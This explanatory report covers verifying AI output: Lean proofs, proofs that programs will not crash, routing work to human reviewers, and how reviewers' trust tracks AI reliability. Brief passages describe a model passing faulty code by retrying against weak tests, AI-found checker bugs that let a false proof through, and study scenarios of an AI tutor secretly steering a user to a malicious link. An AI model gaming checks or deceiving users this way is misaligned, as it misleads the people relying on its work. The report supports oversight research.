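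A test covers only the inputs someone chose, but a proof can cover every case. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. These proofs have so many steps that computers usually check them. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a program called the kernel checks each step. Authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that experts review.

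On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function other than those at −2, −4, −6 and so on have real part ½. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a proof that came as 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person about 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after it arrived.

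They did so by answering four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed eight days earlier. The first was whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People have to judge that, and here they had done so in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement in Mathlib, more than a year before the proof. Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument.

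Software could answer the other three questions, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains:

- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- Does it prove the right theorem? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked from an export that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

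Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that separate checks at the University of Waterloo confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption.

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers, but the 265-page draft still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright. A result can pass through a review chain before anyone understands why it is true, provided people understand what it states.

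### Proofs that programs will not crash

Programmers can use the same method on ordinary software, though until recently this took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

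The proofs build on fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Fuzzing can never try every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that the compiled program would exit normally on all inputs under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover 239 routines through which the fuzz tests feed data to the libraries. A memory-safety error is an improper use of memory, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code because they expect it always to hold.

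The property does not cover whether the output is correct, so a library for decoding images could return the wrong picture every time and still satisfy it. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the 239 routines never reach. They also apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so a mistake in the model could undermine them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to say which properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified".

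Keles sees an advantage in proving facts about the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did, because the guarantee then does not depend on the compiler being correct. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, have many bugs.

### Why these layers rarely share a language model's errors

Language models tend to make plausible mistakes. An invented legal case has a realistic name, court and date, so a second model or a busy lawyer may accept it because it sounds plausible, which is also why the first model produced it. The result of a lookup doesn't depend on how plausible the case sounds, so a model and a lookup are much less likely to make the same mistake than two models are. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) makes the same point about proofs, saying that a model can write nonsense without doing harm because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has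 to try again.

Letting a model retry until it passes a check is safe only if the check accepts almost no faulty work. Suppose a set of tests passes 2% of faulty programs. If a model submits 30 faulty programs, and each has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. This can happen without any attempt to cheat, because the model only has to keep submitting programs until one passes.

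Proof checkers have far fewer gaps, but an AI-assisted search has found some. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The Lean team produced a fix for the kernel bug within an hour of the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the kernel's design. Checkers that apply fixed rules can therefore share errors with each other, even if they share few with a language model.

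A second proof checker is worth running, provided it is up to date and does not copy the first one's design. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was sceptical of extra checkers and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. But a later search with a specialised AI system found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

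Lean has since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so the guarantee does not depend on Claude's judgement. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

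A language model's errors can also carry over into the material it supplies for a rule-based check. Suppose a developer asks a model for an order form that rejects quantities of zero or less, and the model takes this to mean less than zero. It writes a form that accepts zero and a test that expects it to. The test passes because the form does what the test expects, but both contain the same misunderstanding. A person who checks the test, or writes it separately, can catch the error.

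### Checking the question instead of the answer

People don't have to check each step of a formal proof, but they still have to check the statement being proved. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will pass the checker.

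A valid proof may also establish less than a reader assumes. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

Checking a statement is much less work than checking its proof, but it can still be a lot. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that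 they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. That inference is reasonable when the theorem says a list is exact and complete, since most mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false. A proof that a program does not crash is much less reassuring, because a program can do the wrong thing without crashing.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model it. Their company, Runtime Verification, works in this field and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the examples from mathematics support it.

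AI can do some of this work. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, AI agents investigated suspect tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, marking 200 as broken. Teams of five engineers marked 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete repairs pass, which the engineers identified in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. The engineers may have been wrong in some cases, and human experts had missed many flaws in the earlier benchmark. But judging whether a test is thorough enough requires knowing what the program is for, which may not be clear from the code.

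That makes the remaining task hard to hand over completely. Another model can point out that a statement seems too weak or that a case seems irrelevant, but someone who knows the purpose of the work has to decide whether it is right. Keles notes that this gets harder closer to the user, because no formula defines a good user interface. Similarly, software can confirm every citation in a legal brief, but a lawyer still has to read the cases and decide whether they support the client's argument.

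## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Reading cited cases, judging tests and checking formal statements all take time, and AI has increased this work faster than organisations have added reviewers. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that large software organisations were short of reviewers even before AI agents began proposing changes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

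He and colleagues measured the growing load on reviewers at the software company that set out to double its output with AI. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
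|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of code changes that a person approved without comment stayed at about half, so nearly all the decline in human review was in reviews with written comments. AI code reviewers, whose comments developers often reject, covered most of the rest.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not show that the lost reviews were unnecessary. A count of reversals misses undetected defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also did not choose at random which changes went without human review, so the unreviewed changes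 may have been the safer ones. It had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, which makes it a poor guide to other companies.

He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. Otherwise, each busy reviewer makes that decision alone by quickly approving individual changes.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing if it can be expected to prevent a loss greater than its cost. Let p be the chance that the AI output is wrong, L the loss if the error gets through, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, and k the cost of the review. A person should review the case when:

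p × L × c > k

The threshold for p is the cost of a review divided by L × c. If an error costs $5,000, the reviewer catches 70% of errors and a review costs $70, the threshold is 70 / (5,000 × 0.7), or 2%. A case with a 3% chance of error is worth reviewing because the review prevents an expected loss of $105, but a case with a 1% chance is not, because the expected loss prevented is only $35.

When some errors cause larger losses than others, the chance of error alone is not enough to decide which cases to review. With the same reviewer, a case with a 10% chance of a $1,000 error only just repays a $70 review, while a case with a 1% chance of a $50,000 error repays it five times over. If reviewers cannot check every case above the threshold, they should start with those where an hour of their time prevents the largest expected loss. MASAI used a simpler version of this idea, in which a second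 radiologist read only the examinations with the highest risk scores.

The rule assumes that a review never makes things worse. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 1% of correct outputs, and each of those errors costs the same $5,000, the threshold rises from 2% to about 3.4%. The rule also needs the reviewer's catch rate for this AI system's errors, which may be lower than the reviewer's overall rate if the reviewer and the system tend to miss the same things.

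### When reviewers tire

A longer queue can lower the share of errors a reviewer catches. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical day's work was 50. One case is not enough to establish how quickly people tire, but the effect of fatigue on the routing rule is easy to calculate.

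Suppose every case has a 4% chance of a $5,000 error, and a reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 50% to 30% over the day.

| Cases in the day | Catch rate | Threshold | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 70% | 2.0% | $7,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| 51–100 | 50% | 2.8% | $5,000 | $3,500 | $1,500 |
| 101–150 | 30% | 4.7% | $3,000 | $3,500 | −$500 |

The last 50 reviews cost more than they save. A manager who looked only at the day's average would miss this, because an average catch rate of 50% gives a threshold of 2.8%, and every case is above that. When cases can wait, the ones with the most at stake should go to a fresh reviewer.

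Good routing may also make errors easier to spot, because they are less rare in a queue without the safest cases.

### Learning to defer

The routing rule needs estimates of how likely the AI system and the person are to be wrong on each case. Learning to defer is a way of training a system to compare these likelihoods itself. The system combines a model that answers the question with a gate that either uses the model's answer or hands the case to a person.

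In training, the gate receives cases for which the correct answer and a person's answer are both known. For each one, let g be 1 if the gate keeps the case and 0 if it hands the case over. The error to minimise is:

g × (1 if the model is wrong) + (1 − g) × (1 if the person is wrong)

The gate therefore learns to hand over the cases that people judge more accurately than the model, which are not always the ones the model gets wrong most often. If the model is right on 60% of blurred images and people are right on 55%, the gate should leave those images to the model. If the model is right on 90% of another kind of image and people are right on 99%, the gate should send those to people. In practice, g is a probability and training uses a smooth approximation of the formula, because standard training methods cannot directly optimize a count of errors, which changes in jumps.

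This approach needs a record of people's own answers, which an organisation may not have if its reviewers have only approved or rejected drafts. The basic formula also leaves out the resources needed for review and treats all errors as equally bad, though a designer can add weights for both.

Most such systems also treat a person's accuracy as constant, however many cases they have handled. Zhang and colleagues built one that tracks the person's workload, adding one for each case it hands over. It learns to send the person the cases where they are most useful, within a set limit on the share they receive. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods that automated the same share of cases.

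However, the people in that test were simulated. Their accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up and then fell along a curve the researchers had chosen. Their chance of error depended only on workload, so blurred images were no harder for them than clear ones. Real reviewers often struggle with the same cases as the AI system, which reduces the benefit of a gate.

### Escalating cases when the AI system is unsure

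A simpler method uses only the AI system's confidence. Cases below a threshold go to a person, and the system's answers to the rest take effect without review. The method requires no record of people's answers, and an organisation can adjust the threshold to match the number of reviewers it has.

This method can come with a statistical guarantee about the unreviewed cases. Suppose an organisation fixes a threshold, then has experts establish the right answers for 1,000 new cases above it. If the AI system got ten of them wrong, the organisation can be 95% confident that the system's error rate on such cases is below about 1.7%.

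The guarantee holds only if the 1,000 cases are a random sample of the kind of work the system will handle, the experts' answers are correct, and nobody changes the system afterwards. It also applies only to the average error rate, so the system can be much less accurate on some kinds of case. Suppose it is wrong on 20% of handwritten forms and makes no other errors. If handwritten forms make up 5% of the unreviewed cases, the overall error rate is 1%, but it rises to 4% if their share later grows to 20%. The guarantee does not cover escalated cases, where the result depends on the reviewer.

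A confidence score is calibrated if the system is right on 90% of the cases it scores at 90%, 70% of those it scores at 70%, and so on. Calibration alone does not make a score useful for choosing which cases a person reviews. A system that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but because every case gets the same score, the scores can't help decide which ones to escalate.

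### Confident errors

The main weakness of confidence-based escalation is that a person never sees cases where the AI system is confident but wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how much this matters. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 400 online workers questions on specialist knowledge, factual lookups, long texts and whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. The model answered each question 20 times. Its most common answer counted as its verdict, and its average reported confidence in that answer, after calibration, determined whether the question went to a person.

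The researchers tried several routing rules. The simplest sent a question to people if the model's confidence was below a threshold. Another also required people's confidence to be above a second threshold, and a third required the model to be less confident than the people. The researchers used 40% of the questions to set the thresholds and tested them on the other 952.

The model alone was right on 68.9% of those questions, and a majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, only four more correct answers than the model alone. The study was far too small to show that this gain was real.

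| Who was right | Questions | Model's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the model | 266 | 77% |
| Only people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

Perfect routing would have sent people the 85 questions that they got right and the model got wrong, which would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. The actual routing sent them nine of the 85. On the other 76, the model's average confidence was 70%, well above the threshold. The model was least confident on questions that people could not answer either, so a low threshold mostly sends reviewers cases they can't help much with.

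Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because it would send people more of the 85 questions that only they got right but also more of the 266 that only the model got right. Even the best threshold the researchers found with hindsight reached only 69.5%.

The model's confidence was least useful on questions about detecting deception. The researchers tried 39 ways of measuring confidence on 306 of these questions, and none was much better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Choosing cases for human review by type may work better. In one set of conversations, people detected social manipulation, such as an assistant trying to obtain a researcher's email address, while the model detected technical threats such as disguised links. These patterns come from a handful of questions, so an organisation would need to test them on its own cases. It could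 also randomly audit unreviewed cases to find errors the model made with high confidence.

### Giving people suggestions on the hard cases

Xu and colleagues also tested whether AI suggestions could help people answer the questions the model was least sure about. A new group of workers saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without suggestions to 38.3% with them. The model alone scored 37.7%, and a 0.6-point difference on so few questions is negligible. With a majority vote of the people answering each question, the gain from suggestions was much smaller, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

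| | Accuracy without suggestions | Accuracy with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

People gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions. The smaller gain on questions the model got wrong could be due to chance. People adopted 77% of the model's suggestions when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

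The effort of checking seems to be the reason. A suggestion helped when it made the answer easier to verify, for instance by pointing to the relevant part of a long story. On tedious questions, the workers tended to accept a wrong suggestion instead of working through the problem. They also favoured the first suggestion even when the second was correct. They were not experts, and specialists might catch more of the model's errors.

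Another method split each question into smaller ones and sent people only those on which the model's confidence was below 80%. This helped with questions that required several separate lookups, but it failed on every deception question. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model wrote ten questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the question that needed human judgement could not be sent to a person.

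### Measuring where people improve on the AI system

An organisation could test different combinations of automation and human review one by one, but there are too many to try. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a shortcut for yes/no decisions. The organisation needs to measure two things:

- how often the AI system gives each calibrated probability, x, that the answer is yes
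- how often people decide correctly when they see that probability, written V(x)

Both require cases with known answers. The researchers call V a sufficient statistic because it contains everything the designer needs to know about how people respond, including their biases and any loss of effort. If the AI system decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The organisation should automate the case if that probability is higher than V(x) and give it to a person otherwise.

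Suppose an AI system estimates that it has a 90% chance of being right on each of half the cases and a 50% chance on each of the rest, and these estimates are accurate. People who see the estimates are right on 85% of the first half and 62% of the second. Accuracy is 73.5% if people decide every case and 70% if the system does. If the system decides the first half and people decide the second, accuracy rises to 76%.

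The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or on which other cases the organisation automates. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in an online fact-checking experiment. First, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each statement was true. People did worse than the AI system alone when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. When the system gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the system alone.

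The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of several arrangements, then tried them on new participants.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | AI probability | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | No AI prediction for the individual case | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | One of three AI probability levels | 72.5% |
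| People decide everything | AI probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | No AI prediction for the individual case | 68.9% |

The AI system alone was right 73.3% of the time. Automating only the cases where it was confident was more accurate than either full automation or leaving every decision to people. Showing people the AI prediction raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when they decided every case, but made no clear difference when they decided only the cases where the AI was less confident. A prediction close to 50% gives a person little information. Where law or policy requires a person to make every decision, showing the prediction is worthwhile, and showing it as one of three broad levels worked as well as giving the exact figure.

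People did worse than the AI system on confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They also put in less effort when the system was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. The researchers estimate that the lower effort had only a small effect on accuracy.

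All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people working without AI predictions, who did better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for the AI system were also easy for them. Accuracy with full disclosure and no automation was 1.2 points lower than in the first stage, possibly because people judged 40 statements each instead of 30. An organisation should therefore measure V at the workload its reviewers will have.

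The experiment treated all errors as equally serious. Automating the cases where the AI is confident lets through every error it makes in them, but this still maximises accuracy if reviewers would change more correct answers to wrong ones than they fixed. If one kind of error is much worse than the other, such as clearing a patient who has cancer, the organisation needs to measure V separately for that error and may decide to automate less.

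The best division of work also changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues combined their original measurements of people with new assessments from GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, or about three more correct decisions per 100 reviews. At $70 a review, each additional correct decision would cost roughly $2,400, which is worth paying if an error costs $5,000 but not if it costs $1,000.

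## Keeping trust in line with reliability

Once a case reaches a reviewer, the outcome depends on how much the reviewer trusts the AI output. Reviewers rarely know a system's error rate on that kind of case, so they look for clues. In a chain with several layers, an obvious clue is whether the layers agree.

People tend to trust AI systems highly at first. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants trusted language models they had never used before. They relied on the models less only after getting feedback that showed the models' failures. A reviewer who never hears about the errors they approved therefore has little reason to become more careful.

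### How agreement builds trust

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check an article about the film industry against the data behind it. A browser extension gave them four tools. Auto Check returned a verdict on a claim and AI Chat answered questions about it, both using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The other two let participants examine the data themselves, in a table or in charts they built.

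Twelve of the 22 people trusted the AI tools more when different tools agreed and less when their results were inconsistent. Ten people treated agreement as the signal to stop checking. One lost confidence after the two AI tools gave different values for the same correlation, and another stopped using Auto Check for the rest of the session after a single wrong verdict.

The researchers had already assigned verdicts to six claims in the article, so they could compare 79 of the participants' verdicts with Auto Check's.

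| Type of claim | Verdicts | Auto Check right | Participants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the data | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Both did well on sound claims and badly on misleading ones. Most of the mistakes came from one sentence, where the conclusion that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling was based on the true fact that dramas have the highest average rating. A chart of the ratings would confirm that fact and so seem to agree with Auto Check, although neither the chart nor Auto Check had tested the conclusion. Participants got about a quarter of their 79 verdicts wrong, yet their confidence across all of them averaged 6.35 out of 7.

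This was a small exploratory study of people used to working with data and AI, and everyone had all four tools. It describes how people decide when to stop checking, but cannot show that agreement caused their errors.

### When two AI layers agree

A chart built from the raw data at least provides a different kind of check from a language model, whereas a second AI layer may largely repeat the check made by the first.

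Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents contain a serious error, and an AI layer misses 30% of the faulty documents and flags 5% of the sound ones. It passes 885 documents, of which 30 (3.4%) are faulty. The organisation then adds a second AI layer with the same error rates. If the two layers' mistakes are independent, both pass 821 documents, and only 1.1% of those are faulty. If the second layer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 3.4%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, close to the average that Kohli measured among nine models, 2.1% of the documents that both pass are faulty. In all three cases, the reviewer sees that both layers passed a document but cannot tell from this how much the second check adds.

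*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to such ticks. The researchers asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times: from the photographs, from the technical specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the overall verdict was right.

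| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts agree, AI right: people accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Separate verdicts agree, AI wrong: people overruled | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Separate verdicts differ, AI right: people accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Separate verdicts differ, AI wrong: people overruled | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing agreement persuaded people to accept both right and wrong verdicts, while seeing disagreement had almost no effect. The participants had some reason to rely on agreement, because it often carries some information, as it did among Kohli's nine models. But nobody told them how well agreement indicated a correct verdict here, and they received no feedback that would have let them learn this.

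Agreement can also reinforce a person's own mistake. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. When a team's first answer was wrong and one system agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Timing may also matter, since *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people can grow more confident when AI agents come to agree one after another, even without new information.

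### Trust in output nobody has checked

Organisations often respond to these risks by requiring a person to approve each stage of the work. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied a system with this requirement, which uses GPT-4o to help researchers review scientific literature. The system drafts research questions, search terms and a final report, and a person must approve the search, the choice of papers and the report before work continues.

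After about 15 minutes with the system, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Ratings averaged 3.02 out of 5 but varied widely, with 35% of people giving a 4 or 5 and 30% giving a 1 or 2. People who expected to save more time also tended to trust unchecked output more (correlation 0.30).

These are attitudes, not observed behaviour, and some participants may have read "additional" as meaning checks beyond the required approvals. Islam and colleagues also did not measure the quality of the reports, so the study can't show how much trust they deserved. The result still casts doubt on the common design used here, in which a single click satisfies each checkpoint. Someone who already trusts the output can click without reading, so a completed checkpoint doesn't show that the person who clicked checked anything.

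### Deciding before seeing the AI system's answer

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI system's. They can then compare the two and look harder where the answers differ. The safety net in the German screening software worked this way.

Much of the evidence predates current models. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test with 373 participants in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias when people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The doctors who used CORA had also recorded their own answers first, and many still abandoned correct ones.

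A stricter version never shows people the AI system's answer. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared two arrangements for yes/no decisions. In one, a person sees the AI system's advice and then decides. In the other, a person and the AI system answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. They simulated the tie-break by combining existing judgements from ten datasets, which covered tasks including skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and the detection of fake videos.

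The tie-break was more accurate in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The difference comes from how each arrangement handles disagreements, which arise in about 34 of every 100 cases.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
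| A second person, who has seen neither answer | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, so they were good at resisting wrong advice but bad at using correct advice. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, but often made the same mistake as the AI system because some cases are hard for both.

The tie-break therefore gains 7.8 correct decisions where the AI system is right and loses 4.3 where the AI system is wrong. If accepting a wrong AI answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, it is better to show the advice and let the first person decide. The tie-break also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Most of the AI systems in these data are old, and no organisation used the arrangement in real work, so a trial with current models could give a different balance of gains and losses.

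### Sources and explanations

Showing sources lets a reviewer test an answer against something outside the AI system, but getting people to read them is difficult. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in earlier experiments clicked on links to sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own study, 208 people checked factual claims with two source documents built into the screen, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

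Participants used the AI system's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to a useful degree. Every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped them do this. The only alternative to using the verdict was to "do more research", which carried no penalty and gave participants a cue that many reviewers lack.

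Sources take time to read and can mislead. The researchers had removed publishers' names, and some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics. Doctors who used CORA were much more likely to accept a wrong answer if at least one source seemed to support it.

People may check documents less when they get an explanation, partly because the explanation takes less effort to read. In the experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 83% of people who got no explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. The explanations did not make people accept more wrong verdicts, perhaps because people could still open the documents with a click.

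Mishra and colleagues also tested explanations. With them, people accepted right verdicts more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%) but overruled wrong verdicts no more often (37.7%, compared with 40.0% without explanations). Overall accuracy improved because most of the verdicts were right. People who saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations made the right decision 66.9% of the time, up from 61.8% with the overall verdict alone, but below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every verdict.

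Persuading people to accept more of the system's verdicts is therefore worthwhile if all errors are equally harmful and the system is more reliable than they are, but risky if the reviewer is there to catch rare, serious errors. Compared with the overall verdict alone, the full display led people to accept right verdicts in an extra 7.2% of all cases and wrong ones in an extra 2%. The display does more harm than good if missing an error is more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right answer. The increase in missed errors could be due to chance, so this threshold is only a rough guide.

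Explanations help more when they point to something the reader can verify. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five earlier studies with a total of 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In the trivia tournaments, explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But features that did not predict whether an AI system was right, such as quotations, also swayed players.

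### Confidence displays

A confidence score could help reviewers decide which answers to examine closely, and people do respond to it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues found that participants used the AI system's verdict 63% of the time when its reported certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was lower.

A confidence score helps only if it separates right answers from wrong ones in the cases where a reviewer needs help. In the trivia tournaments, when people and AI systems disagreed, choosing the answer by the system's stated confidence was little better than chance. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%.

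Some systems in the tournaments ran on models as old as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may do better. The trial with ChatGPT-5.1 is more encouraging, since cues about the likely accuracy of its advice raised physicians' scores. A model's wording can also provide such cues. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers when a model writes something like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the phrasing.

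The main cost is calibrating the scores on the organisation's own cases, which it has to repeat whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Making checks cheaper

If reviewers skip checks because the effort exceeds what they personally stand to lose, the most direct remedy is to reduce the effort, for example by showing documents on the screen instead of linking to them. Few other remedies reduce the reviewer's work.

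Checks that take less effort must also suit the people who use them. In Nguyen-Truong and colleagues' fact-checking study, ten participants treated a chart they had built themselves as decisive, and people turned to the chart builder 55 times after Auto Check had finished. But one participant avoided building charts because it was "too much of a mental task", and so had only AI tools to rely on.

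Suppliers of AI output have much control over how hard it is to check. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a result for only 38%. When only the code is available, a reviewer can read it but may have to redo the experiment to check a claim.

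### Learning where a system fails

Reviewers can also learn a system's weaknesses from examples of its past errors. General training seems not to be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of it and still did worse when the advice was wrong. Lessons from past errors may not carry over between fields. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites evidence that people struggle to predict how a model will do in one field from its successes and failures in another.

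Experience with a particular system helps more. Over the trivia tournaments, the share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18%, though the players may also have improved at the game. On some questions, the AI systems could answer without asking anyone, and teams could turn off a system they distrusted. Eight of the nine teams scored more by doing this than they would have by leaving the systems on. But teams made 73% of these decisions later than was ideal, often after the system had already lost them points.

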